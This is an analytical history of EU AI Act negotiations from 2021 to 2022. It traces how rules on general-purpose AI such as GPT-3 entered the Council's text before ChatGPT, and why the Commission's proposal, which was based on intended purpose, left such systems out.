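# How general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act negotiations before ChatGPT

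## What general-purpose AI is and how an EU law is negotiated

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. People can use general-purpose AI, such as the technology behind the chatbot ChatGPT, for many different tasks. The final law sets duties for companies that build this kind of AI, but the Commission's proposal did not.

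Most accounts of the change centre on ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. AFP's headline *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) is typical of the press coverage that followed. Coulter and Mukherjee's Reuters article, *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, described members of the European Parliament "racing to update" the rules in April 2023. Academics have given much the same account. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023.

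The Council of the EU, the half of the legislature in which national governments negotiate, had settled its text, including provisions on general-purpose AI, before ChatGPT came out. Czechia, which was chairing the Council, sent the other governments the final version on 11 November 2022, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported. The governments' ambassadors in Brussels agreed to it on 18 November, according to Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022). The official minutes, the Council of the EU's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2022), record that the committee "prepared this item" for the ministers. Germany added a statement that it supported the text but still wanted improvements.

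Ministers formally adopted the text on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release. The Council of the EU's account of the meeting, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022), records unanimous support. In principle a minister could have reopened the text in those six days, but the provisions on general-purpose AI had already been in drafting for a year, so ChatGPT is unlikely to explain them.

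The Reuters account is about Parliament, and it describes Parliament well. As late as February 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members steering the law through Parliament, told the agency that generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) was "not going to be covered" in depth. ChatGPT may well explain what Parliament did in 2023, but it cannot explain why the governments acted in 2022. Uuk (2026) makes a similar criticism of the popular story in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, though he works for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigned for the change.

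### One system, many uses

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI put on sale in 2020, is a good example from the period. OpenAI (2020) opened access to its models that June through an API, a connection that lets another company's software send in text and get text back. Most AI products at the time did one job, but OpenAI advertised this one as a "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on virtually any task in English. Customers did not have to train a model themselves. They included a few examples of what they wanted in the text they sent, and the model continued the pattern. A shop could send three customer complaints, each followed by the name of the right department, then a fourth with no department, and GPT-3 would try to supply the missing name. Given different examples, the same model would summarise a contract.

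OpenAI also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in its own products. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications were using the model by March 2021, and it was producing about 4.5 billion words a day. General-purpose AI was therefore already a commercial product when the Commission published its proposal less than a month later, though few people outside the industry had heard of it.

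To build a system for a single task, engineers using the older method that Gstrein and colleagues describe collect examples, label them, and train a model to predict the labels. For every new task they start again with new examples and a new model. The model can be unreliable even within its task. One that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did significantly worse on similar scans from another. In the 2010s developers turned to transfer learning, in which they train a model on a large dataset and then adjust it for new tasks. Systems like GPT-3 extend this approach with far more data and computing power, and they develop abilities that nobody designed. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to process natural language, but it also turned out to be able to write rudimentary computer programs (Future of Life Institute, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, 2022).

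In its drafts of 2021 and 2022, the Council called such a product a "general-purpose AI system", meaning an AI system that performs generally applicable functions, such as answering questions or recognising images, and that people can use in many contexts. In 2023 Parliament used a related term, "foundation models", for models that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The final law has rules for "general-purpose AI models", which are the trained models underneath the systems.

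FLI explained the idea with examples of image-recognition software. Software that finds signs of skin cancer has one intended purpose, as does software that finds potholes in pictures of roads, and software that can do both has two. A general-purpose system has many more, plus uses that its developer never intended.

It is not always clear which systems count as general-purpose AI, and this affects how to read the drafts. A speech recogniser does only one thing, but a court, a call centre and a car maker can all use it, so it seems to meet the definition as well as GPT-3 does. FLI's list of influential general-purpose systems included AlphaStar, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II. That is hard to reconcile with FLI's description of systems for "many different tasks in various fields". An official who objected in 2022 to rules on general-purpose AI may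 therefore not have been thinking of anything like GPT-3.

This was awkward for a law about uses. Under the Commission's scheme, a system's obligations depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider stated for it. (The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name.) If that use fell in one of the law's sensitive areas, the system was high-risk and had to meet the main requirements. Uuk gives the example of software that screens job applicants, which would face strict obligations, while a spam filter would not. A company could build either on GPT-3. Several parties along what officials call the value chain might then be responsible for the screening tool: OpenAI, the firm that turned its model into a recruitment product, and the employer who bought the product. Much of the argument over the drafts was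 about how to divide the duties among them.

### From proposal to law

Most EU laws start with a proposal from the Commission. It goes to the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and to the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit. Each may amend the proposal, and it becomes law only if both agree on the same text. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council try to merge their versions in informal meetings called trilogues, which the Commission also attends. The procedure allows for three readings, but according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, more than 85 per cent of these laws pass at the first or at the beginning of the second.

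Before the Council can negotiate with Parliament, the governments have to agree among themselves, which they do on three levels. National officials first go through the proposal article by article in a working party, which for the AI Act was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, or Telecom Working Party. The more sensitive questions go up to the ambassadors' committee, known as Coreper. Ministers then adopt a position called the general approach, which shows Parliament where the governments stand and gives the Council's negotiators their mandate. It has no legal force of its own, and much of it may change in the trilogues.

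The Council presidency, which chairs most of these meetings, passes from one government to another every six months. Portugal held it when the Council received the AI Act proposal, followed by Slovenia in the second half of 2021, then France and then Czechia. The presidency also gathers the other governments' comments, then drafts and circulates a new version of the proposal, called a compromise text.

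Slovenia's first redraft shows how this works. The Slovenian presidency explained in the cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that it had asked governments on 12 October for written comments on the first 29 articles, giving them two weeks to reply. Eighteen answered. Slovenia then redrafted part of the proposal but ran out of time for Articles 8 to 22. It marked additions in bold and deletions with strikethrough, and presented the text to the working party on 30 November.

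Control of the draft matters because working parties take no binding votes. Under the Council of the EU's (2018) handbook for incoming presidencies, the chair may hold an informal poll, but the chair draws the conclusions, and the presidency decides when a file is ready for the ambassadors. Between meetings, the chair can talk to individual governments and to the Commission. The chair can put the wording it wants in the draft, while a government that objects to a sentence has to persuade the chair to remove it or find enough allies to make it untenable.

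The handbook says that a presidency must be neutral and may not favour its own country's preferences. It also acknowledges that somebody has to suggest compromises when talks stall, "which inevitably means that political choices have to be made". In a talk to the Public Affairs Council (2026), one speaker called the presidency the "Power Broker" and told lobbyists to influence positions before they become fixed.

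This power is limited because a presidency lasts six months, its text eventually needs the support of ambassadors and ministers, and the next presidency can rewrite an unfinished draft.

The procedure also limits what anyone can find out afterwards. In principle, working parties do not have to keep a record of their proceedings, and the usual output of a meeting is the next compromise text. Conversations between a chair and a delegation may leave no trace. Anyone trying to work out why a provision changed has to rely on the successive drafts, whatever the governments put in writing, and the recollections of people who often have a stake in the answer.

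### Who might have changed the text

Outside campaigners, above all FLI, may have been responsible, since they saw the gap in the proposal and pressed for somebody to close it. Or the governments may have acted on their own initiative, because their officials worried about who in the value chain would end up carrying the duties. Commission officials may also have steered the drafting, since they went through the entire proposal with the governments in the Telecom Working Party, according to the French presidency's progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). More than one of these explanations can be true, because a national official can pick up an argument from a campaigner and a presidency can take its wording from the Commission.

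The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit listed in the EU's register of lobbyists. Its stated aim is to promote the benefits of technologies and reduce their risks, and it became known in AI policy for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of principles for governing AI. It published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021, a little over three months after the Commission's proposal. Uuk, its head of European policy, recalls that FLI and others warned in that month's public consultation that the proposal did not address general-purpose AI.

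When France proposed in May 2022 to extend the law to general-purpose systems, FLI announced it under the headline "France backs major FLI position". *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) added that FLI had advocated the change since the first draft. The headline is fair in that France proposed the kind of change FLI had asked for, but this does not show that France did so because FLI had asked. Jones mentions a workshop "just prior to this development", but it was for assistants in the European Parliament, who do not write the Council's drafts.

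The difference matters to people who fund policy campaigns or judge whether they work. The AI Act applies to some of the largest technology companies in the world. If a small non-profit got general-purpose AI into it, that is about as good a return as advocacy can hope for, and a reason to fund more of it. If the governments would have acted anyway, the non-profit doesn't deserve the credit, and that credit can't justify further spending. If Commission officials were responsible, a campaigner might have done better to spend the time with them. An advocacy group cannot easily tell which is true from its own records, because they show what it asked for and what happened next, but not what would have happened if it had kept quiet.

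### Timeline, April 2021 to December 2022

- 21 April 2021: The Commission adopts its proposal for the AI Act. The Telecom Working Party starts discussing it under the Portuguese presidency.
- 4 August 2021: FLI publishes its position paper.
- 29 November 2021: Slovenia circulates the first, partial compromise text, with a new article on general-purpose AI systems.
- 11 January 2022: The Telecom Working Party discusses the Slovenian text under the French presidency.
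- 20 April 2022: Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, publish their draft report.
- May 2022: France proposes to bring general-purpose AI systems under the law.
- 1 July 2022: Czechia takes over the presidency.
- 25 October 2022: Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reports on a letter in which ten civil-society groups ask for duties on the providers of general-purpose AI systems.
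- 11 November 2022: Czechia sends out the final version of its compromise text.
- 18 November 2022: The ambassadors agree to it.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 6 December 2022: Ministers adopt the general approach.

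## Why the Commission's 2021 proposal left general-purpose AI out

The European Commission modelled its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) on the EU's product safety laws. Under those laws, a company that makes toys or medical devices must make sure they meet certain requirements before selling them, and it puts the CE mark on them to show that they do. This method suits a manufacturer that knows what its product is for, but the developer of a language model often has little idea what its customers will do with it. The proposal had no rules for that situation.

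### How the proposal worked

Article 3 defined an AI system broadly, as software that uses any of a list of techniques, including machine learning, to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. GPT-3 clearly fits this definition, so general-purpose AI was not entirely outside the law. But the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems. Under Article 6, a system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an independent safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. It was also high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas. In *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, given on the day the Commission adopted the proposal, Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager used software that filters job applicants' CVs as one example of a high-risk system.

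Both routes depended on the system's intended purpose, which under Article 3 included "the specific context and conditions of use". A regulator would establish that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The software's capabilities alone did not determine its classification, so a company could sell a program as a spam filter without meeting the main requirements, but would have to meet them to sell the same program as a CV filter.

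Providers of high-risk systems also had to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that they could expect from ordinary human behaviour. This duty applied only once a system was high-risk, so a developer did not become the provider of a high-risk system just because it could foresee customers using its model for recruitment. The Commission could not easily have closed this gap later, because Article 7 allowed it to add uses to Annex III only within the eight areas already listed there.

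The provider of a high-risk system had to manage the system's risks, use good-quality training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. It also had to give customers proper instructions and make the system accurate and secure. Before selling the system, it had to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the requirements. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider would do this check itself. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500.

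### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a large developer sells access to a language model through an API and advertises it for any task that involves text. A firm with ten employees uses the model to build a recruitment tool. The tool sends the model a job description and a CV, asks for a score from 0 to 100, and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it to decide whom to interview.

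The recruitment firm is the provider of a high-risk system because it developed the tool, sells it under its own name, and says it is for ranking job applicants. It has all the duties described above, even though another company trained the model that gives the tool most of its abilities. The Commission intended this. According to recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a single provider should take responsibility for a high-risk system whether or not it designed the system.

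The supermarket is a "user", the proposal's word for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Article 29 requires it to follow the recruitment firm's instructions, make sure any data it enters is relevant, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls and report serious incidents.

The developer has almost no duties under the proposal. It is the provider of an AI system, but the high-risk duties do not apply to it because it has not stated a high-risk purpose. It could choose to follow a voluntary code of conduct. The proposal contained a few transparency rules for other systems, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot, but these would not help a firm that needs to know how the model treats CVs.

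Under Article 28, a company that substantially modified someone else's high-risk system already on the market, or changed its intended purpose, became its provider, and the original provider no longer counted as one. If a university bought the recruitment tool and converted it to rank applicants for degree courses, the university would take over the provider's duties. But this rule covered only systems that were already high-risk. The language model was not, so changing its purpose would not by itself have made the recruitment firm a provider. The firm is a provider because it markets a high-risk system of its own.

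The distinction doesn't affect the recruitment firm, but it could matter a great deal if the supermarket bypassed the firm, opened its own account with the developer and pasted the CVs into the model. The supermarket would then have given a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, and Article 28 had no rule for that. A regulator could argue that the supermarket had developed a new system by writing instructions for the model and put it into service for its own use. The supermarket could answer that it had only used someone else's product. If the supermarket was right, nobody was the provider of a high-risk system, although the applicants faced the same risk as before.

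### What the small firm could not do alone

A company that was clearly the provider might still be unable to comply with the law. The recruitment firm could test its own tool, but several of its duties depended on facts that only the developer had.

| Duty | What the recruitment firm can do alone | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare the scores | The model's known weaknesses and the results of the developer's own tests |
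| Training data (Article 10) | Check any examples that it adds itself | Where the training text came from, how the developer prepared it, and whether anyone examined it for bias |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the tool, its instructions to the model and its tests | A description of the model and how the developer trained it |
| Security (Article 15) | Test whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding text in their CVs | Evidence that nobody tampered with the training data |

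The duty on training data was the hardest to meet. Under Article 10, the data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". A developer that had trained its model on a huge collection of text from the web could hardly show that the data met this standard, even if it opened all its records to the recruitment firm. Read literally, the article might have ruled out building any high-risk product on a model like GPT-3.

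Updates are another problem. If the developer replaces its model with a newer version, the tool may score the same CVs differently. The proposal required a new conformity assessment after any change that might affect compliance, so the recruitment firm would need to know about the new version, preferably in advance. The developer had no legal duty to tell it. The firm could ask for a contract clause requiring notice, but a company with ten employees that buys access on standard terms has little bargaining power.

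Giving all the duties to the developer would not have solved this, because some of them require knowledge of the final use. Article 9 required tests to show that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and Article 10 required the data to reflect the setting in which people would use the system. The developer does not know that a supermarket is choosing whom to interview, or which applicants the supermarket has turned down, and the supermarket in turn needs information that the developer has.

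### Recital 60

The Commission did see part of this problem. In recital 60 it wrote that, because the AI value chain is complex, third parties "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and users to help them comply. These third parties included suppliers of software, components, data and "pre-trained models", such as the developer in the example.

But a recital, which comes before the articles of an EU law and gives the reasons for them, cannot create a duty by itself. A court can use it to interpret an unclear article, but here there was no article to interpret. Articles 16 to 29 set out the duties of providers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors, users and providers' representatives in the EU, but gave none to a company that only supplied a model. If the developer refused to describe its training data, it would not have broken any article, and the recruitment firm would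 still have to prove to the authorities that its own tool complied.

### Whether a general purpose could be high-risk

All this assumes that the developer's model is not itself high-risk, and the proposal was less clear about that than it looks. The definition of intended purpose did not require a narrow purpose, so a company that advertises a model for any task involving text arguably intends people to use it for ranking job applicants too. But the definition also referred to a "specific context", which a company with thousands of unknown customers cannot give. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, assume that GPT-3 had no intended purpose.

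The final law kept this definition, and the Commission interpreted it strictly in draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*). Under these guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider's documents present it as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses (quoted in Smith, 2026, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*).

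If regulators had applied the same interpretation to the 2021 text, the developer would have had to meet the full requirements or prohibit use for recruitment in its terms. But the guidance came five years later, so it is poor evidence of what the Commission meant in 2021.

### Whether the omission was deliberate

The Commission may never have considered general-purpose AI, or it may have considered it and decided that it needed no rules. Recital 60 mentions pre-trained models, so its drafters knew that companies built products on models they had not trained. But they may not have had anything like GPT-3 in mind, since the term also covers narrower models, such as an image recogniser that a firm adapts to find potholes.

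The proposal's basic design was older than GPT-3. The Commission set it out in a White Paper in February 2020, four months before OpenAI opened access to its models. Boine and Rolnick quote the White Paper's test, under which the Commission would consider "whether both the sector and the intended use involve significant risks". They argue that the Commission kept to its plan while the technology changed, which they call an example of path dependence, where earlier decisions shape later ones.

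The Commission's plan may have seemed sensible in 2020 because the best-known AI controversies of the previous few years involved statistical tools with a single job. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against Black defendants. The company Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to aim political messages at voters. Officials with these cases in mind would naturally ask what a system was for and whether its data was biased.

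This is plausible, but customers had been using GPT-3 for ten months when the Commission published its proposal. The dates alone don't show whether officials overlooked GPT-3 or noticed it and saw no reason to change course. Boine and Rolnick also repeat the mistaken claim that policymakers noticed the gap only after ChatGPT came out.

The impact assessment, in which the Commission compared ways to regulate AI, is better evidence of a conscious choice. According to the summary in the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the options ranged from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. The strictest option would have covered GPT-3. The Commission chose instead to regulate high-risk systems and let providers of other systems follow voluntary codes of conduct, partly to keep compliance costs down. Most respondents to its consultation on the White Paper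 had also preferred rules based on risk to rules for all AI.

So the Commission knowingly left most AI systems without mandatory requirements, and on the usual reading these included general-purpose AI. But this does not mean it considered rules for general-purpose AI and rejected them. The options in the summary differed in how many systems they covered and how strict they were, and none dealt with how to divide duties between a model's developer and the firms that build on it. Vestager's speech also gives no sign that the Commission had considered rules for general-purpose AI. Her examples included spam filters, a chatbot that helps people book tickets and a system that decides who can have a mortgage, which each do one job, and she did not mention systems without a fixed purpose.

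The most direct evidence comes from minutes of Council meetings obtained through freedom of information requests by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), the group's report on the AI Act, says the minutes show that the Commission at first saw no need to define general-purpose AI systems "as only high-risk use is regulated". The Commission thus appears to have left them out deliberately, on the reasoning that a general-purpose system used for recruitment would fall under the rules on recruitment, and one with no sensitive use would not need regulating.

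It is less clear that this was the Commission's reasoning in April 2021. Schyns quotes only those few words and doesn't date them. The minutes pictured beside the quote are from 17 May 2022. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* confirms that the Telecom Working Party discussed a French text on the subject that day. If the remark comes from that meeting, the Commission gave this explanation more than a year after its proposal, when governments had already begun to press the issue. The minutes may also be one delegation's notes, because the group requested its Council documents through Sweden's representation in Brussels.

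The most likely explanation is that Commission officials knew about suppliers of pre-trained models, thought it enough to regulate the company at the end of the supply chain, and did not treat systems like GPT-3 as a separate problem. If so, the omission followed from a deliberate choice about whom to regulate, but there is little sign that anyone in the Commission decided anything about general-purpose AI in particular before the proposal came out.

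### The case for regulating uses

The Commission wanted to impose costs only where there was a serious risk, and the same technology can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A mistake by a spam filter makes somebody miss an email, whereas a mistake by a CV filter can keep somebody from getting a job. A law that regulated the underlying technology would put the same burden on both. Vestager told journalists that the framework therefore "doesn't look at AI technology itself" but at how people use it and what for.

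The Commission also wanted a law that legislators would not have to rewrite for every new technology, so it aimed to make its definition of AI "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". A list of sensitive uses should stay current longer than a list of model types, because a use such as recruitment will still be sensitive when companies no longer use language models for it. On this view, GPT-3 needed no rules of its own. The example partly supports this, since the recruitment tool was high-risk from the day the small firm put it on sale.

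Boine and Rolnick object that a law built around intended purposes cannot deal properly with systems that have none. They compare adding such systems later to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The recruitment example suggests a more practical objection, that the law gives the duties to a company that cannot fix the problem. Suppose the model gives women lower scores for warehouse jobs. The recruitment firm can discover this and change its instructions to the model, but it can't retrain the model. Other firms that use the same model for recruitment would each have to find the fault and work around it, while the one company that could correct it in the model itself would have no duty to do so. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation in August 2021 raised the same gap.

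The Commission could have met this objection while still regulating uses. It could have kept its list of high-risk uses and turned recital 60 into an article requiring suppliers of pre-trained models to give their customers the information they needed to comply. The developer would then have had to answer the recruitment firm's questions, even if the model itself was not high-risk.

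## Who raised the gap between April and November 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its position paper on 4 August 2021, almost 12 weeks before governments had to submit written comments on the proposal, so national officials had time to read it. They could also have seen the same criticism in other replies to the Commission's consultation that month. FLI saw the problem early, but the date does not prove that anyone in the Council learned of it from FLI.

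Officials had also been discussing the proposal for more than three months by then. The Slovenian presidency described the talks in a progress report that the Council of the EU issued on 22 November 2021. The Telecom Working Party met several times under the Portuguese presidency between April and June, and Portugal held a workshop on the proposal's main choices on 8 June. Slovenia held a meeting on 6 July and a workshop on 15 July. Any question officials raised at these meetings and workshops about how the law would treat a system like GPT-3 would have come before FLI's paper.

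The talks became more frequent in the autumn. The working party met seven more times between 7 September and 16 November, and Slovenia ran four more online workshops for experts from the national capitals. By the end of these sessions, the Commission had presented the whole text in detail and governments had given their first reactions. Telecoms ministers also discussed the proposal by video for half a day on 15 October. They asked for more work on its scope, its definitions and the requirements for high-risk systems, and worried about the burden on small companies. General-purpose AI does not appear in the summary of their discussion.

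### What the governments were worried about

Slovenia asked governments to send written comments by 26 October. (The progress report dates the request to 5 October, not 12 October.) The General Secretariat of the Council put 17 of the 18 replies into one document, *Artificial Intelligence Act – Consolidated table of comments* (2021), which sets each comment beside the provision it concerns. The table does not include a reply from Germany.

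Many of the comments were first reactions. Finland did not yet have an official position, the Netherlands had a caretaker government, and Denmark was still consulting its ministries. Slovakia sent only remarks, complaining that it had no time to draft amendments.

Their biggest concern was the definition of AI. At least ten of the 17 governments thought it too broad or too vague, and Portugal called it "absurdly vague". Most of them wanted to keep ordinary statistics and software with fixed rules out of the law. This would not have helped OpenAI, because GPT-3 counted as AI under every definition they suggested. Estonia, for example, wanted the law to cover only the more complicated kinds of machine learning, which would have included GPT-3.

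Some governments doubted the whole scheme. Czechia suggested deleting all the rules on high-risk systems unless the Commission could prove they were necessary. A year later, Czechia chaired the talks in which governments agreed to extend those rules to general-purpose AI.

Only three governments, Estonia, Spain and Slovakia, mentioned general-purpose systems or GPT-3 by name in the public part of the comments on Articles 1 to 17, which include the definitions and the main requirements. Several others raised related questions about components, open-source software or the division of duties.

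| Government | What it asked for | What this would have meant for a developer like OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Judge a system by its foreseeable uses, or allow for several purposes | In |
| Spain | Define general-purpose systems and exempt them from the rules on misuse | Recognised in the law, with lighter duties |
| Slovakia | Say so in the text if the law is to leave out "general purpose" software | No stated preference |
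| Finland | Keep harmless uses and their components out of the high-risk category | Out, at least where the use is harmless |
| Portugal | Divide duties among everyone who contributes to a system, and protect open-source work | A share of the duties, not defined |
| Denmark | Consider a finer division of roles | Undecided |
| Poland | Require technical documentation for every AI system | In, with moderate duties |
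| Belgium | Settle who must reduce a risk that comes from the model | No stated preference |
| France | Narrow the definition of a provider and drop warnings about misuse | Lighter duties |

### Estonia and GPT-3

Estonia identified the problem most clearly. It pointed out that some new systems may have no intended purpose, and gave GPT-3 as an example of a system with many possible purposes. (It called GPT-3 Microsoft's, although OpenAI had built it and Microsoft only had a licence.) Estonia made the point about both the definition of intended purpose and Article 8, under which a high-risk system's intended purpose helps determine how it must comply.

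Estonia wanted to replace "intended purpose" with "foreseeable use", following the Commission's proposal for a new regulation on general product safety. It argued that a product should not cause harm in any use its maker could reasonably foresee, whether or not the maker intended that use. As a fallback, it suggested that the law refer to "intended purposes" in the plural.

These two changes would have had very different effects. The developer in the recruitment example sells a language model for any task involving text, so it can easily foresee that somebody will use the model to rank job applicants. If foreseeable use decided whether a system was high-risk, the developer would probably have to meet the full requirements, even if it never mentioned recruitment in its advertising. The plural would change much less, because the developer would still decide which purposes to state and could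 leave out recruitment.

However, a test based on foreseeable use would require a language model's developer to prepare for nearly every sensitive use in the law, because people can use the model for almost anything. The developer could not meet some of the requirements, such as testing on data that reflects the setting of the final use, for all those settings at once. Estonia did not explain how a developer could comply.

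Estonia did not follow the idea through in its own amendments either. It rewrote the rule on training data so that the data had to suit "the intended purpose of the AI system", the phrase it had asked the Council to replace, and it kept that phrase in its version of the risk-management rules. Estonia had seen that a system like GPT-3 did not fit the law, but it had not worked out what the law should require instead.

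### Spain's definition

Spain was the only government to draft a definition of "general purpose AI systems" in the public comments on these articles. It described them as systems for solving "miscellaneous problems", such as recognising text, speech or images, and added that their intended purpose would be defined when somebody deployed them.

Spain then used the term in one other place, to exempt general-purpose and open-source systems from the rules on reasonably foreseeable misuse. It explained that nobody could cover every misuse of "general purpose models" that "a myriad of providers" would later use. Estonia and Spain both recognised that the developer of such a system cannot list all its uses. Estonia concluded from this that the law should cover more than the uses a developer states, while Spain wanted the developer to have fewer obligations.

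The exemption itself would have changed little, because the duty to consider misuse applied only to systems that were already high-risk. The definition could have mattered more. If a system's purpose is fixed only when somebody deploys it, the recruitment firm chooses the purpose of its tool and has to meet the requirements. The developer has supplied a system with no purpose, so it probably doesn't have the duties that depend on one. Spain's text would have named general-purpose AI in the law but left most of the compliance work to the developer's customers, much as the Commission's proposal already did.

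But Spain did not rule out duties for developers. It also amended the definition of an AI system to mention systems built on other AI systems, which it said would help allocate responsibilities between the companies involved, though it did not specify which company should do what.

It is also unclear which products Spain had in mind, because it named none and gave no reason for its definition. Its examples are the kind of tools that many companies sold in 2021 to read scanned documents or transcribe speech. Its reference to "models" suggests that it may also have been thinking of language models. An exemption that seems reasonable for the simpler tools may seem less so for a language model that can summarise medical notes and rank job applicants.

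### Slovakia and Finland

Slovakia doubted that a provider could always state an intended purpose clearly. Sometimes, it wrote, only the organisation using the system can do so. It wanted new ways of sharing responsibility, including collective ones, instead of holding a single company responsible for everything. The Commission's proposal let national governments add duties for users, but Slovakia did not think this would solve the problem, because each country might choose different duties.

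Slovakia then said that if the law was meant to leave out "general purpose" software and open-source libraries because they had no definable purpose, the text should state this. It did not say whether it favoured leaving them out, but its other comments suggest some unease about doing so. For instance, it complained that the proposal covered the risks of individual products but not those that arise when AI systems interact.

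Finland came closer to asking for an exclusion, though it did not use the term "general-purpose AI". It argued that a system identifying ethnic minorities from their faces should be high-risk, and perhaps illegal, but that a car may use the same image recognition technology to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag. Finland wanted the law to state that neutral and beneficial uses, and their components, were not high-risk merely because they shared technology with a dangerous product.

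This is a good argument against regulating image recognition itself. The car is a strange example of a harmless use, though, because a mistake could kill the pedestrian. Finland's request would also protect a supplier whose component ends up in a harmless product, but it does not settle the hardest question, which is what the supplier owes a customer who uses the same component in a high-risk product.

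### Who should do the work

More governments commented on the division of duties than on general-purpose AI itself. Portugal, which wrote the most about this division, objected to the definition of a provider because an AI system almost never has a single developer. Developers build on each other's work, often starting with open-source software and sharing the result for others to adapt. Portugal asked which of these contributors "develops an AI system" and wanted a more detailed list of roles, with suitable duties for each.

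Portugal also argued that many of the provider's duties depended on things only the user controlled, and that a provider could not foresee every use of its system. It was more worried about a provider having to answer for what its customers do, which is nearly the opposite of the small recruitment firm's problem of needing information from the developer. Moving duties from providers to users would help the provider Portugal had in mind, but it would not require the developer to give the recruitment firm that information.

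Denmark was also unsure about the proposal's list of roles, and was still considering whether the law needed to divide them more finely to reflect the different ways of developing AI, including "building on top of existing systems". Poland noted doubts about who in the value chain should do what, and when. The Netherlands wanted clearer rules for organisations with more than one role, particularly public bodies that develop AI for their own use. The supermarket that skips the recruitment firm and builds its own tool on the developer's model would be in a similar position.

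In a passage about liability, Belgium asked who must reduce the risk when a system is risky, for example by adapting the model. It mentioned two obstacles: somebody else may own the model, and a customer may be locked in to one supplier. It also asked whether companies could settle the matter by contract, and warned that the user might then end up with all the responsibility. The ten-person recruitment firm could find this hard to prevent because it has little bargaining power.

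In its comments, Poland wanted every AI system to have technical documentation, whatever its level of risk, which would have covered general-purpose AI too. One aim was to let people trace what a developer had borrowed from elsewhere. Poland also suggested a risk analysis for every system. GPT-3's developer would then have had to document how it built the model, even though the model had no stated purpose. Poland did not ask for developers to give this information to their customers, so the recruitment firm might still have had trouble getting it. Poland also supported the definition of intended purpose that Estonia wanted to replace, so it probably did not have GPT-3 in mind.

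Some governments also worried about updates. Finland pointed out that public bodies and companies develop these technologies together, in complicated supply chains, and that the components change constantly. Denmark thought that a software update or training on new data should not normally count as a "substantial modification", the kind of change that would require a new conformity assessment. Denmark's approach would save the recruitment firm a lot of work when the developer updates its model, but nobody would have to reassess the tool before the supermarket used it, even if the scores had changed.

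Portugal, Slovakia, Czechia, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Spain, Sweden and Finland asked the Council to soften or clarify the requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", or called it unrealistic. The Commission had told them in the workshops that it did not expect perfect data, and several wanted the text to reflect this. GPT-3 could hardly have met the requirement, and a softer rule would make it easier to build high-risk products on large language models, but none of the nine governments gave that as a reason.

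### Open-source software and AI assistants

Open-source developers publish their code or models for others to use, often without knowing who will use them or why. They therefore face the same difficulty with intended purpose as OpenAI, though they may have much less money for lawyers. Portugal feared that the law might treat researchers who upload models to public repositories, or the companies that run those repositories, as providers. Spain wanted to exclude open-source AI unless its developers offered it as a working product.

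France worried that the definition of a provider, which included anyone who develops a system "with a view to" selling it or putting it into service, could be read to cover research and open-source work. It also wanted to drop the duty to warn customers about risks from foreseeable misuse, because it thought such misuse was too difficult to predict. Spain had given much the same reason for its exemption. Nothing in France's published comments on these articles suggests that seven months later it would propose to bring general-purpose AI under the law.

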